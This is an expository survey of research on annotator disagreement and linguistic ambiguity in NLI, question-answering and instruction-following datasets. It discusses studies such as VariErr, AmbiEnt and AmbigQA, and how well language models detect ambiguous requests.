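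The researchers inferred these causes from the sentences and didn't ask the annotators for their reasons. One person drew up the list, and when two people with graduate training in linguistics applied it separately to 110 pairs, their agreement coefficient was 0.69. A possible cause doesn't always produce disagreement. On 18 per cent of the pairs where a word's meaning was in doubt, at least 80 annotators in 100 still chose the same label.

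Some of the disagreements involve no second reading. In one premise, a speaker says "It's absurd but I can't help it", and Sir James nods. Asked whether it follows that Sir James thinks it's absurd, 63 people chose entailment and 35 chose neutral. They may all have understood the words in the same way and differed only over how strongly a nod indicates agreement. Jiang and de Marneffe distinguish this uncertainty about the world from uncertainty about how to interpret a sentence. "Next Friday" is a case of uncertain interpretation, so it is more relevant to instructions than Sir James's nod.

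### Readers who see only one scenario

An annotator can also read a sentence in a valid way and still choose the wrong label, because she doesn't notice that another reading exists. Elazar, Basmov and colleagues (2020) found this in *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing*, which studied sentences that leave out an action. For example, "I started a new book" doesn't say whether the speaker is reading the book or writing it. Linguists call this *complement coercion*, because a verb like "start" needs an activity and the reader has to supply one.

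Elazar and colleagues took sentences containing phrases such as "finished pleading his case" from books and deleted the second verb to make the premise, using the original sentence as the hypothesis. Three Mechanical Turk annotators judged each pair. All had strong work records and a perfect score on a qualifying test, but their Fleiss's kappa over 76 pairs was only 0.24, compared with 0.61 to 0.7 in similar studies. Elazar and colleagues stopped collecting labels, judged a subset themselves, and agreed with each other about as poorly.

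Three annotators each chose a different label for an example whose premise ended "as the young man finished his case". A reader who pictures a courtroom will choose entailment, since the man must have finished pleading, while one who pictures him packing a briefcase will choose contradiction. Elazar and colleagues argue that neutral is correct because the sentence fits both scenes. They add that a reader who has settled on one scene finds it hard to imagine the other.

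This explanation is plausible, but nobody asked the annotators what they had pictured. The form of the questions may also have contributed to the disagreement. Annotators said whether the two sentences described the same event and whether the longer one added information, and the researchers derived the label from those answers, recording "neutral" if both were yes. A reader who thought only of a courtroom could have felt that "pleading" added information.

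If Elazar and colleagues are right, the annotator's reading is valid but the label is wrong, because "entailment" means that the premise leaves no other possibility open. Similarly, someone who receives Ana's message and thinks only of the 16th has read it reasonably, but is wrong to suppose that there is nothing to ask about. Elazar and colleagues propose letting annotators discuss an item so that each hears the scenes the others imagined.

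### Looking for ambiguity first

In *From Disagreement to Understanding*, Jayaweera and Dorr (2025) propose starting from the text instead of the annotators. A natural language inference (NLI) system would first decide whether a sentence pair is ambiguous, then identify the kind of ambiguity, write a separate version for each reading, and only then judge the inference. AmbiEnt, a 2023 dataset of ambiguous sentences, already includes such rewrites.

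They argue that ambiguity in a text remains no matter who labels it or what the instructions say. Clearer instructions can fill a gap in the guidelines, so they treat disagreement caused by such gaps as a flaw in the task. Annotators' habits have to be judged case by case. Accepting a small addition may reflect a real difference in how people read, while relying on shared words is more likely to be an error.

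The proposal is untested, and Jayaweera and Dorr acknowledge that no established method separates disagreement caused by ambiguity from other kinds. They also use "ambiguity" for everything that Jiang and de Marneffe had called uncertainty in sentence meaning, which includes Sir James's nod, where a rewrite would have nothing to clear up, and even typing errors. People can also misread an ambiguous sentence, so a label on one isn't necessarily valid. With a reliable detector, a test designer would know where to expect several readings, but she would still have to decide whether a particular dissenter had found a valid reading or made a mistake.

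### Asking the annotators again

In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked the people who disagreed to tell mistakes from valid second readings. They built their dataset, VariErr, in two rounds.

1. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs drawn at random from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI. Most of the four were master's students in computational linguistics, and one was the paper's first author. They could give a pair more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label they chose. The result was 1,933 labels with explanations.
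2. At least a month later, the same four people judged all 1,933, their own included, with the names removed. They said whether each explanation made sense for its label, and could answer "I don't know".
3. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it to that pair still accepted their own explanation.

In one item, the premise is that a newspaper might charge only 5 or 6 cents apiece for preprints, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose entailment, with the explanation "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper." In the later round, all four annotators rejected this explanation, including the one who wrote it. Two others chose neutral because the premise gives only the low end of the price, and all four accepted that reason. The fourth chose contradiction because the premise mentions cents and not dollars. Two of her three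 colleagues thought her explanation made sense, but she later rejected it herself, so her label counts as an error.

Overall, annotators still accepted 1,712 of their own explanations, or 89 per cent. The 500 pairs had 878 distinct labels between them before this check and 749 afterwards, so 129 labels (15 per cent) were errors by the definition above. Those errors can have affected at most 129 pairs, or 26 per cent. Weber-Genzel and colleagues report that annotators identified their own errors on 188 pairs, or 37.6 per cent, so that figure must use a broader definition. It presumably includes every pair with at least one explanation that its author no longer accepted.

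Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tried a filter that kept an explanation if at least two of the other three annotators accepted it.

| Labels kept | Distinct labels per pair | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those that an author still accepts | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those that colleagues accept | 1.28 | 0.69 |

If every disagreement came from a mistake, a perfect filter would leave one label per pair, but neither filter does. The pairs came from ChaosNLI, where disagreement is unusually common, so the same filters might leave fewer second labels in an ordinary dataset.

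### What the second round can miss

The rise in alpha to 0.69 is less impressive than it looks because colleagues removed the labels they disagreed with, which was bound to raise agreement among the rest.

Votes from fellow annotators can also remove a reading that half the panel supports. In one item, the premise is "Students of human misery can savor its underlying sadness and futility", and the hypothesis is that these students will be delighted to see how sad it is. In the second round, two annotators accepted entailment, because to savour something is to enjoy it, and rejected neutral. The other two did the opposite. The votes left neutral as the only label because annotators' votes on their own explanations don't count. One of the two who accepted entailment had written its explanation, so it received only one vote that counted. One of the neutral explanations came from an annotator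 who had since changed her mind, so the votes of both its supporters counted.

Annotators' judgments of their own explanations seem fairer to minority readings, but they miss mistakes that the annotator still believes. One annotator labelled the same item a contradiction because they took "savor" to mean "understand" rather than "enjoy", but later rejected that explanation. If the annotator had kept believing it, VariErr would have recorded a misunderstanding of English as a valid reading. A valid reading could also have been recorded as a mistake, because annotators saw all the explanations for a pair together, and one who noticed that she was alone may have rejected her own defensible answer.

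Seeing the other explanations also helped people notice readings they had missed. In another item, Tommy "brought the picture down with terrific force on his head", and the hypothesis is that Tommy hurt his head. Three annotators had chosen entailment, and one of them had also chosen neutral because "his" might refer to another man. When the other two read that explanation a month or more later, they accepted it and still accepted their own. This is a single example, but it's what Elazar and colleagues would expect if annotators shared the scenes they had imagined.

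VariErr also shows that a label's popularity is a weak guide to whether it is a mistake. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the dataset's 878 labels by how many of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators had chosen each one. The 100 least popular included 35 errors, compared with about 15 in a random 100. Rare labels were more often wrong, but most of them still had an annotator who stood by the reason for choosing them. When the labels were ranked by how many of the other VariErr annotators had accepted their explanations, the 100 least accepted included 47 errors. GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, found 46 in its top 100 when it judged the explanations.

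Later work suggests that an explanation is weak evidence until someone compares it with the alternatives. Because two rounds of expert labelling are expensive, *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used four language models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to write and judge the explanations. The models could leave a label unexplained, but they gave reasons for nearly all three labels on every pair, whereas VariErr's annotators together had defended fewer than two. The larger Llama model gave its explanations an average score of 0.85 out of 1 when it scored them one at a time, but only 0.65 when it saw all its explanations for a pair together. Newer models may be more selective, but a designer who accepts any label that comes with a reason will probably accept too many.

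### A statistical model of labels

Survey researchers have long treated an answer as a true value plus some error. Someone who watches three hours of television a day may report two hours on one occasion and four on another. Chew and colleagues, in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, apply this idea to labelling. The true value now belongs to the item, and the error has three parts:

label = true value + item difficulty + annotator tendency + momentary noise

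*Item difficulty* affects everyone who labels the item. *Annotator tendency* is a person's stable inclination, such as a habit of choosing "neutral". *Momentary noise* covers tiredness, distraction and anything else that might lead the same person to answer differently on another day. Because labels can't be added, the three terms are combined into a hidden score instead. The higher the score, the more likely the annotator is to give the correct label.

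This version assumes one truth for everyone. If the answer key has the 16th, a Londoner who chooses the 9th is wrong however consistently she does it. Chew and colleagues therefore extend the model so that each annotator can have a truth of her own:

annotator's own truth = shared truth + her stable difference in reading this item

The Londoner is now right to label the message as meaning the 9th. If her phone rings and distracts her, and she clicks the 16th instead, she has made an error, even though her label matches the answer key.

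If an annotator labels a message once and disagrees with everyone else, that label can't show whether she read the message differently or was briefly distracted. If she labels it again some weeks later, a stable reading should produce the same answer, while a random slip usually won't recur. Ordinary datasets rarely include repeated labels, but VariErr comes close because its annotators went back to their own explanations.

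Chew and colleagues look at who accepts whose explanations to decide whether one shared truth or individual truths suit a task better. They estimate how much the chance of acceptance varies with the item, the person who wrote the explanation, the person judging it, and the pairing of writer and judge. If there is one shared truth and some items are hard, acceptance should vary far more with the item than with anything else. If people have their own truths, acceptance should vary more with the writer and the pairing, because certain people will regularly find each other's reasoning sensible.

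### Whose truth does VariErr fit?

The estimates for VariErr are mixed.

| Source of differences in acceptance | Variance |
|---|---|
| The judge | 1.16 |
| The item | 0.94 |
| The pairing of writer and judge | 0.23 |
| The writer | 0.02 |

By these figures, an average judge accepts an explanation of an average item about 90 per cent of the time. The rate falls to about 76 per cent for a judge one standard deviation stricter, and to about 78 per cent for an item one standard deviation harder.

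Chew and colleagues conclude that VariErr fits individual truths better than a shared one, but their estimates only partly support this. They say individual truths should make the variance for writers and pairings much larger than the variance for items, and here both are much smaller. Only the variance for judges is larger, and a judge can be strict without reading the sentences differently. There were also just four judges, so one unusually strict or lenient person could account for much of that estimate. Chew and colleagues expect most tasks to be a mixture of individual and shared truths, and VariErr looks like one. They also warn that two annotators may agree regularly because they share a shortcut or had the same training.

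The results of two further analyses were opposite because their definitions of an error differed. When an error meant choosing a label other than the one whose explanations were most widely accepted, errors depended more on the item than on the annotator. When it meant rejecting one's own earlier explanation, errors depended heavily on the annotator and hardly at all on the item. A typical annotator would reject about 7 per cent of her own explanations, and one who was a standard deviation more self-critical would reject about 21 per cent. VariErr's own count of errors therefore depends heavily on how readily each of four people changes her mind.

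Some other results are less informative than they seem. Chew and colleagues found that the odds of departing from the consensus were nine times higher on ambiguous items. But they called an item ambiguous if annotators had judged more than one label valid, and on such an item somebody has usually defended a label other than the consensus, so much of this result follows from the definition. They also estimated momentary noise by scoring each label with and without considering its explanation, rather than by having people label an item twice.

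The wording of a pair helps little in finding the errors. Sentence length and the number of shared words hardly predicted errors in these analyses. Choi likewise found no detectable difference in VariErr's error rate between hypotheses with words such as "not", "only" and "most" and those without.

### What better work can remove

Reviewing apparent disagreements can remove many of them. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic online comments, annotators reviewed the answers on which they differed. They corrected errors and identified answers that were compatible, meaning that they differed but were all correct at once. Before the review, annotators had given identical answers on between 34 and 82 per cent of comments, depending on the question. After the corrections, and with compatible answers counted as agreement, they agreed on at least 72 per cent of comments for every question. Most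 of the remaining differences came from interpretations that the annotators recognised as valid even when they didn't share them.

Carelessness can also show up as a pattern over time. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes a project that labelled political text in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. In every batch, annotators disagreed most often over whether a text was negative or neutral, which fits the indirect way that Setswana speakers express political criticism. In the later batches, disagreement rose across all pairs of labels at once. This more likely means that annotators had begun to label without paying attention, which a project manager can correct while leaving the disagreements over indirect criticism as they are.

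Annotators who disagree have often looked at the same evidence. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined a collection of hate speech in which annotators marked the words that led them to each label. The overlap between their marked words averaged 0.59 (where 1 means identical) when they chose different labels and 0.57 when they chose the same one. People who had misread a post would probably have marked different words. The overlap doesn't show that both labels were valid, since someone who misunderstood what counts as hate speech could still mark the right words.

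Better guidelines remove some disagreement, but not all. The annotation project in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) began with about 50 trial items, which its organisers used to find and fill gaps in the instructions. Five annotators then labelled each item, and they still disagreed on some. The paper argues that unclear guidelines can't be the reason, because all five gave different labels on only about 1 per cent of items. That argument is weak, since an unclear instruction would more often split people into two groups than five. Still, the trial makes unclear instructions a less likely cause.

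According to *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), an interview study, annotators should be retrained or filtered out when they haven't followed the instructions, but the instructions should be revised when they don't contain enough information to decide the label. The study also cites earlier research in which managers often treated every low-agreement label as an error. A manager who does that will retrain or dismiss people who had found a second valid reading.

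A designer can catch slips in reading Ana's message by showing annotators their answers again a month later, alongside everyone else's reasons. The designer can also supply missing context by including the date on which Ana wrote. Even after these steps, careful annotators from London and Glasgow may still choose different Fridays. A guideline saying that "next Friday" means the 16th would make them agree, but Ana hasn't read the guidelines, so their agreement wouldn't show which Friday she meant.

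## What do datasets of ambiguous sentences and questions show?

A test designer could record both possible dates for "next Friday" instead of writing a guideline that fixes one meaning. Since 2020, researchers have built several datasets in roughly this way. They record a set of acceptable readings for each item, and each reading usually has a *disambiguating rewrite*, a version of the text reworded to allow only that reading. For Ana's message, the rewrites might be "Book the room for Friday 9 October" and "Book the room for Friday 16 October". Annotators then only have to agree that both dates are possible, even if they would choose different ones.

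In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can agree on that much. Their dataset, AmbiEnt, has 1,645 pairs of premise and hypothesis, 35.2 per cent of them ambiguous. Each ambiguous pair has two or three of the usual NLI labels and a rewrite for each label. A pair counts as ambiguous only if its readings lead to different labels. Ana's message is therefore ambiguous when paired with the hypothesis "Ana wants the room on 9 October", but not with "Ana wants a room", which follows from either reading.

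Liu and colleagues chose or wrote 142 pairs, drawing on linguistics textbooks and older datasets. For the rest, they started from pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed and had a language model write new pairs in the same pattern. Linguistics students labelled 2,616 of these, two students to a pair, and wrote the rewrites. Liu and colleagues then merged each pair's two sets of annotations and added readings that both students had missed. 1,503 pairs remained after discards. Because the whole procedure was designed to find ambiguity, the 35.2 per cent can't be used to estimate how common ambiguity is in ordinary text.

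AmbiEnt also excludes pairs that are merely vague, such as "He is six feet tall" with the hypothesis "He is tall". But vagueness divides annotators too, as in the example of the place that once held forty thousand people, so the dataset covers only some causes of disagreement.

### Nine workers and three tasks

One item in AmbiEnt closely resembles Ana's message. Its premise is that it is March and a couple plan to schedule their wedding for "next December". Its hypothesis is that they plan to schedule it for next year.

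Liu and colleagues gave ambiguous items like this one to nine Mechanical Turk workers each. The workers, who had passed a qualification test and had experience with NLI, did three tasks in order.

1. They saw the original pair and chose one label.
2. They saw the ambiguous sentence alone with three candidate interpretations, and said whether each was possible. Two of the candidates were usually the dataset's rewrites. The third was a *distractor*, which Liu and colleagues made by machine-translating the sentence into Yoruba, a West African language, and back into English.
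3. They labelled three new pairs, in which each candidate replaced the ambiguous sentence.

The wedding item came out like this:

| Wording of the premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "next December" | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| "December next year" | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| "the coming December" | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Agreement between workers on the ambiguous items, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.12 for the original sentences, hardly better than chance, and 0.67 for the rewritten ones. Workers accepted the dataset's readings as possible 96.7 per cent of the time. On average, 93.7 per cent of the workers on an item accepted all of its readings, so most people who had chosen one reading could see the other when shown it.

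Some of the rise in kappa was bound to happen because the annotators had written each rewrite to produce a particular label, sometimes by nearly repeating the hypothesis, as "December next year" does. Workers still disagreed about a few rewrites. When the premise was that John and Anna "are both married", seven workers chose neutral for the hypothesis that they are not a couple, but two chose entailment. Presumably those two thought that nobody would say "are both married" about people married to each other.

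Liu and colleagues conclude that ambiguity explains much of the disagreement in single-label tasks. Their experiment supports this for the sentences they tested, all of which they had already judged ambiguous, so it can't show how much of the disagreement in an ordinary dataset comes from ambiguity.

### Would the workers have accepted anything?

The workers also accepted 46.7 per cent of the distractors, which were wrong interpretations, so their acceptance of the right ones is weaker evidence.

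But many of the distractors weren't wrong. The wedding sentence, translated into Yoruba and back, became "It is March, and they are to be married in December", which loses little except the word "next", and eight of the nine workers accepted it. A sentence about interesting seminars next quarter became "exciting conventions in the next half", and only one worker accepted that. If workers accepted every faithful distractor at the first rate and every unfaithful one at the second, an overall rate of 46.7 per cent would mean that about 46 per cent of the distractors were faithful, which is plausible for machine translation.

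So the workers were probably not accepting everything. But the experiment doesn't show how often they would accept a plainly wrong reading. Measuring that would require distractors that are certain to be wrong, such as one that moves the wedding to November.

The experts' limited agreement is a bigger problem for the dataset. Four of its creators independently reviewed the same 50 items and decided whether each label applied. Their kappa was 0.65 for entailment, 0.62 for contradiction and only 0.44 for neutral, even though they had spent weeks discussing difficult items and developing common standards. The sample is small, but the result suggests that even people who know what to look for agree only moderately on which readings a sentence has.

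The workers had an easier job because someone had already listed the readings for them. Making the list is harder because the designer might not think of the 9th.

### Why a rewrite helps when context doesn't

The success of the rewrites seems to conflict with the 2019 experiment in which people who read a whole paragraph disagreed at least as much as people who read a sentence. A paragraph and a rewrite both give the reader more information, but perhaps each rewrite addressed a particular doubt and the paragraphs did not.

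A newer dataset makes this explanation less convincing. *AmbiStory* (Gehring and Roth, 2025) contains 1,899 very short stories, each built around a *homonym*, a word with two distinct meanings. In one story, Alice and Jeremy grow fruit at home and are running out of it, "so they went out for a date". Each beginning appears in three versions. One has no ending, and the other two have endings that different people wrote to favour one meaning or the other. In this example, the couple goes to a Hawaiian restaurant in one ending and to a large supermarket in the other.

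At least five people rated, from 1 to 5, how plausible one of the meanings was in each version. Across 19,049 ratings, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.506. About half of the ratings were 1 or 5, and 3 was the least common, so people usually had a preference. They sometimes overlooked a rarer meaning. When a story mentioned "lousy" hotel blankets, everyone gave the meaning "very bad" a 5, while "infested with lice" got only 2s and 3s.

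The endings clearly influenced readers. Adding one changed a meaning's average rating by 0.80 points, and the two endings to the same beginning produced averages 1.18 points apart. But the spread of ratings was not significantly smaller with an ending than without one, although Gehring and Roth had expected the endings to remove much of the disagreement.

Gehring and Roth deliberately kept some weak endings. In one story, a man who has rehearsed for years waits on a big stage "for his cue", and it ends with him ready to play snooker. The billiard-cue meaning still received an average rating of only 2.8. Stronger endings might have reduced disagreement.

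Even a well-chosen ending is only evidence, and readers have to decide how much weight to give it. Someone who learns that Alice and Jeremy went to a supermarket must still consider whether a couple might go there on a date. Rewriting the sentence to say that they went out to buy a date would make the meaning clear. This probably explains the 2019 result as well. More context gives people more to infer from, and they infer different things, while a rewrite removes one of the readings.

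*Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models. They usually answered more accurately when a question had been rewritten using background information than when the same information was placed before the original question. The exceptions were tests that demanded more reasoning. Nobody seems to have made this comparison directly with people, by giving some readers an ambiguous sentence with a hint and others a rewrite of the same sentence. The existing studies of people used different sentences and measured disagreement in different ways.

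A rewrite also helps only if its writer knows which reading was intended. The nine workers agreed on what each version of the wedding sentence meant, but their agreement doesn't show whether the couple are marrying this year or next. Ana could rewrite her own message correctly, but an annotator could only write both versions.

### Questions with more than one answer

AmbiEnt's design was partly based on an earlier dataset. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) started from 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. Workers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each question. If they found several, they edited the question as little as possible to fit each answer. For example, the question of when the first Harry Potter film came out has two answers, because the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. In the parts of the dataset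 reserved for testing models, more than half of the questions had more than one answer.

This is a different kind of ambiguity from Ana's. She knows which Friday she means, but the person who asked about Harry Potter may not have known that there were two dates. Many of these ambiguities become noticeable only when someone looks up the answer. The asker may not have meant anything specific enough to decide between the answers, although most people would presumably want the cinema date if asked.

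For the test questions, two workers listed answers independently and a third checked their lists. Min and colleagues measured agreement with an *F1 score*, which is 100 when two lists of answers are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. If one worker gives both Harry Potter dates and the other gives only the cinema date, the F1 is 67. The two workers' lists had an average F1 of 60.8. When Min and colleagues compared their own answers with the checked lists for 50 questions, the average was 89.0. As with AmbiEnt, people agreed much more about a list of readings once someone had collected them.

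Later researchers have found faults in the lists. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) describes a review of 1,679 of the questions under a stricter definition that counts a question as ambiguous only if its answers conflict. The question of where the oldest bristlecone pine stands isn't ambiguous by this definition, because a mountain, a state and a country can all be correct at once. The review changed 206 questions from ambiguous to unambiguous and 15 from unambiguous to ambiguous.

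The rewrites have problems too. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) selected 96 of the questions and corrected their rewrites by hand to make a more reliable test. It found that some questions had a second answer only because a rewrite had changed the question's meaning. Other questions lacked a valid reading, or had rewrites that were still ambiguous. The claim that over half of the questions are ambiguous therefore depends heavily on the definition of ambiguity, and fewer of them would force a choice between conflicting answers.

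### Instructions with details left out

Niwa and Iso (2024), in *AmbigNLG*, applied the same idea to instructions. They took 2,500 tasks that ask a model to produce text, with instructions such as "Your task is to summarize them." This instruction leaves out how long the summary should be and what it should emphasise, so it is underspecified rather than open to two distinct readings. They distinguish six kinds of missing detail: background, keywords, length, outline, style and theme. They add sentences to the instruction, such as "Answer with 10 to 20 words," instead of writing a separate version for each reading. By their count, about 75 per cent of the instructions lacked at least one kind of detail and 35 per cent lacked several.

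Language models did most of the work of deciding which details were missing from the instructions. Each task came with a reference text, which Niwa and Iso treated as the output the user wanted. A version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on human-written examples was given this text and proposed details to add. Niwa and Iso kept a proposal only if GPT-4 judged that it made the instruction clearer and if it brought GPT-4's outputs significantly closer to the reference text. When they compared GPT-4's judgments with people's, the two matched in 91 per cent of cases.

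With the added details, GPT-3.5's outputs gained 15.02 points on ROUGE-L, which measures how much a text's wording overlaps with a reference text. Two open models, LLaMA-2 and Mixtral, each gained about 8 points. Adding a general piece of advice, produced by the same steps, raised GPT-3.5's score by only 1.47 points.

These gains are hard to interpret because the details came from the reference text, and Niwa and Iso had kept the ones that moved outputs towards it. The experiment shows that models can use a missing detail once they have it, but not that the user had that detail in mind. Someone who asks for a summary about climate change without giving a length may be equally happy with 15 words or 150. The 75 per cent is the share of instructions for which some detail would bring the output closer to one particular text. The share that a person would find unclear might be quite different.

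### Can language models find the second reading?

Language models did badly on AmbiEnt when Liu and colleagues published it in 2023. Liu and colleagues gave each model four worked examples and asked it to write and label the rewrites for a new item. On a sample of 50 items, three workers judged whether each rewrite was a possible reading and labelled it themselves. GPT-4 did best, with 32 per cent of items correct, and ChatGPT got 18 per cent. The dataset's own rewrites had passed a similar check, with nine workers, on 89.7 per cent of items.

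Even the 32 per cent may be too high, because models sometimes passed by attaching the hypothesis or its opposite to the sentence, without identifying which words were ambiguous. In a separate true-or-false test, GPT-4's accuracy was 63 per cent, when guessing would give 50. It also contradicted itself on 76 per cent of the pairs of readings in that test, agreeing that the sentence could mean either one, that it could *only* mean the first, and that it could *only* mean the second.

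Nobody seems to have repeated the rewriting test with models from 2025 or 2026. In the closest retest, *Correct-Detect*, Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025) gave 62 ambiguous items from AmbiEnt to two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Their prompts invited the models to answer "ambiguous", which is easier than writing out the readings. Yet GPT-4o gave that answer for none of the items with one prompt and 21 per cent with another. Llama gave it for at most 2 per cent.

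Shore and colleagues also tested models on sentences with pronouns. In "The sister-in-law texted Amanda because she is moving abroad soon", either woman could be moving. In "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question", "he" is fairly clearly Matthew. This test included o3, a 2025 model that works through a problem before answering.

| Who answered | Ambiguous sentences recognised | Clear sentences answered correctly |
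|---|---|---|
| People | 78% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, asked only the question | 23% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, invited to answer "ambiguous" | 83% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1, invited to answer "ambiguous" | 6% | 86% |
| o3, invited to answer "ambiguous" | 73% | 42% |

The invitation mostly made GPT-4o call more sentences ambiguous, whether they were or not. But the comparison favoured the people, who could answer "probably Amanda", which counted as correct on a clear sentence and as recognising the ambiguity on an unclear one. The models had to name someone or say "ambiguous". Even on the clear sentences, people chose "definitely" for the expected person only 51 per cent of the time, so a model that called one of them ambiguous wasn't always being unreasonable.

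GPT-4o's results also depended greatly on the task. With the same instruction to stop and consider whether there was enough context, it recognised 90 per cent of the ambiguous pronouns but only 21 per cent of the ambiguous items from AmbiEnt. One possible reason is that AmbiEnt's NLI task already has a "neutral" label for cases of doubt. Neither figure measures the model's general ability to recognise ambiguity.

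Models do better when they are given the reading to judge. On AmbiStory, the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 rated 82 per cent of the items close to the human average, meaning within one standard deviation or one point, whichever was larger. Always answering 4 would score 56 per cent. The best human rater in each group scored 89 per cent on average, so typical raters presumably scored lower than that. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026), from a competition built on these stories, reports 79 per cent for GPT-4o with a more detailed prompt.

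Finding a reading without help is harder for models, as it is for people. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) tested openly available models on 900 ambiguous Chinese sentences. The models often missed alternative meanings and tended to produce far-fetched ones when explicitly asked for them.

### Recognising ambiguity and acting on it

A model may also identify a question as ambiguous and answer it anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave 1,000 of Min and colleagues' questions to ten models, the newest being GPT-4.1, released in 2025. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models correctly labelled 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones, but they also labelled many of the clear ones ambiguous. Errors in the dataset probably don't explain these false alarms, because the stricter review relabelled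 very few unambiguous questions as ambiguous.

When Su and Cardie simply asked the questions, the same models usually answered more than 95 per cent of them. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5 per cent of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask even less often and made them more likely to judge a question unambiguous, but no better at recognising the ambiguous ones. Finding an answer in the passages may have made a question look clear, even when the passages also supported a different answer.

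Newer models behave similarly unless told otherwise. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in conversations with a simulated user. They took 1,142 ambiguous questions from the same dataset, with 3,649 readings in total, and ran a separate conversation for each reading, in which the user wanted only that reading. A conversation counted as clean if the model made no wrong assumption and asked no repeated or irrelevant question. Claude Opus 4.6 kept 30.5 per cent of its conversations clean, and GPT-5.4 kept 31.8 per cent clean.

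A model that always picked one of the listed readings and answered without asking which was meant would be right in one conversation per question, or 1,142 of 3,649 (31 per cent). Both models did about as well as this.

Dutta and colleagues then told GPT-5.4 to ask for clarification whenever it detected ambiguity. Its wrong assumptions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but it repeated itself and asked irrelevant questions so often that only 24.6 per cent of conversations were clean. A more careful prompt, refined using examples of both kinds of mistake, raised the share to 39.5 per cent. The default scores therefore understate how well GPT-5.4 can handle ambiguity.

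## How often do people disagree about real instructions?

Researchers seldom ask annotators what people's requests to a language model mean. They usually show annotators two responses and ask which is better, so they have to infer any disagreement about the request from disagreement about the responses.

Suppose one response to Ana's message books the 9th and another books the 16th. Annotators from London and Glasgow may well prefer different responses because they understand "next Friday" differently. If both responses book the 16th and one adds a page about catering, the annotators may still disagree, but only because some of them like long answers. If they all prefer the short answer, their ratings won't show that they understand the date differently. Ratings of responses therefore include many disagreements that aren't about what the request means, and miss some that are.

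### Which response is better?

This way of collecting judgments spread with InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI introduced in 2022. OpenAI made it using *human-feedback training*, which further trains a model on people's ratings or demonstrations of responses. According to *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), labellers compared several responses to the same prompt and rated each one's overall quality from 1 to 7. OpenAI used the comparisons to train a *reward model*, a program that predicts which response people would prefer, and then trained the language model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. Most later developers have asked labellers only to choose between two responses.

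Published datasets of such choices often give only one pooled judgment per pair of responses, which hides any disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgments behind two of these datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose prompts come mostly from real conversations with chatbots. For each of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, four annotators chose the better response and said whether it was much or only slightly better. For the 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and Zhang and colleagues treated the difference between the two scores as a preference.

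A pair of responses has "diverging" preferences if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39 per cent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2 had diverging preferences. Under a stricter definition, which requires each response to have an annotator who strongly preferred it, the shares were 11 per cent in MultiPref and 15 per cent in HelpSteer2, so which dataset has more disagreement depends on the definition. The agreement coefficients, which count large differences more heavily than small ones, were 0.27 and 0.39 respectively.

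To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues examined samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes. Besides disagreements over refusals, they found these:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |
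| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

Disagreement over one pair can have several causes. Three of the researchers independently classified another 50 pairs from each dataset, and their agreement coefficients were 0.68 and 0.62, so the shares are approximate.

The category of underspecified requests covers pairs of responses that follow different valid interpretations, so it includes what this report calls ambiguity. One user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other displayed the program's command prompt and asked what to do next. A user who wanted to practise database commands would prefer the command prompt, but the request also fits a user who wanted the model to speak in character.

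If 20 per cent of the diverging pairs in MultiPref involve an underspecified request, those pairs make up about 8 per cent of the dataset. The same calculation gives about 5 per cent for HelpSteer2. Both figures are well below Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's estimate that one inference pair in five has a sizeable second group of raters.

These figures don't show that requests are clearer than sentence pairs. They include an unclear request only if the two responses follow different interpretations of it, and two language models may well follow the same one. Annotators may also fail to notice a second interpretation. The figure of 5 to 8 per cent is therefore probably much too low as a count of unclear requests, though it may be too high as a count of disagreements that a clearer request would have prevented, because some of the same pairs also differed in length or format. Niwa and Iso's figure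 of 75 per cent is at the other extreme, since it counts every instruction where an added detail brought the output closer to a particular text.

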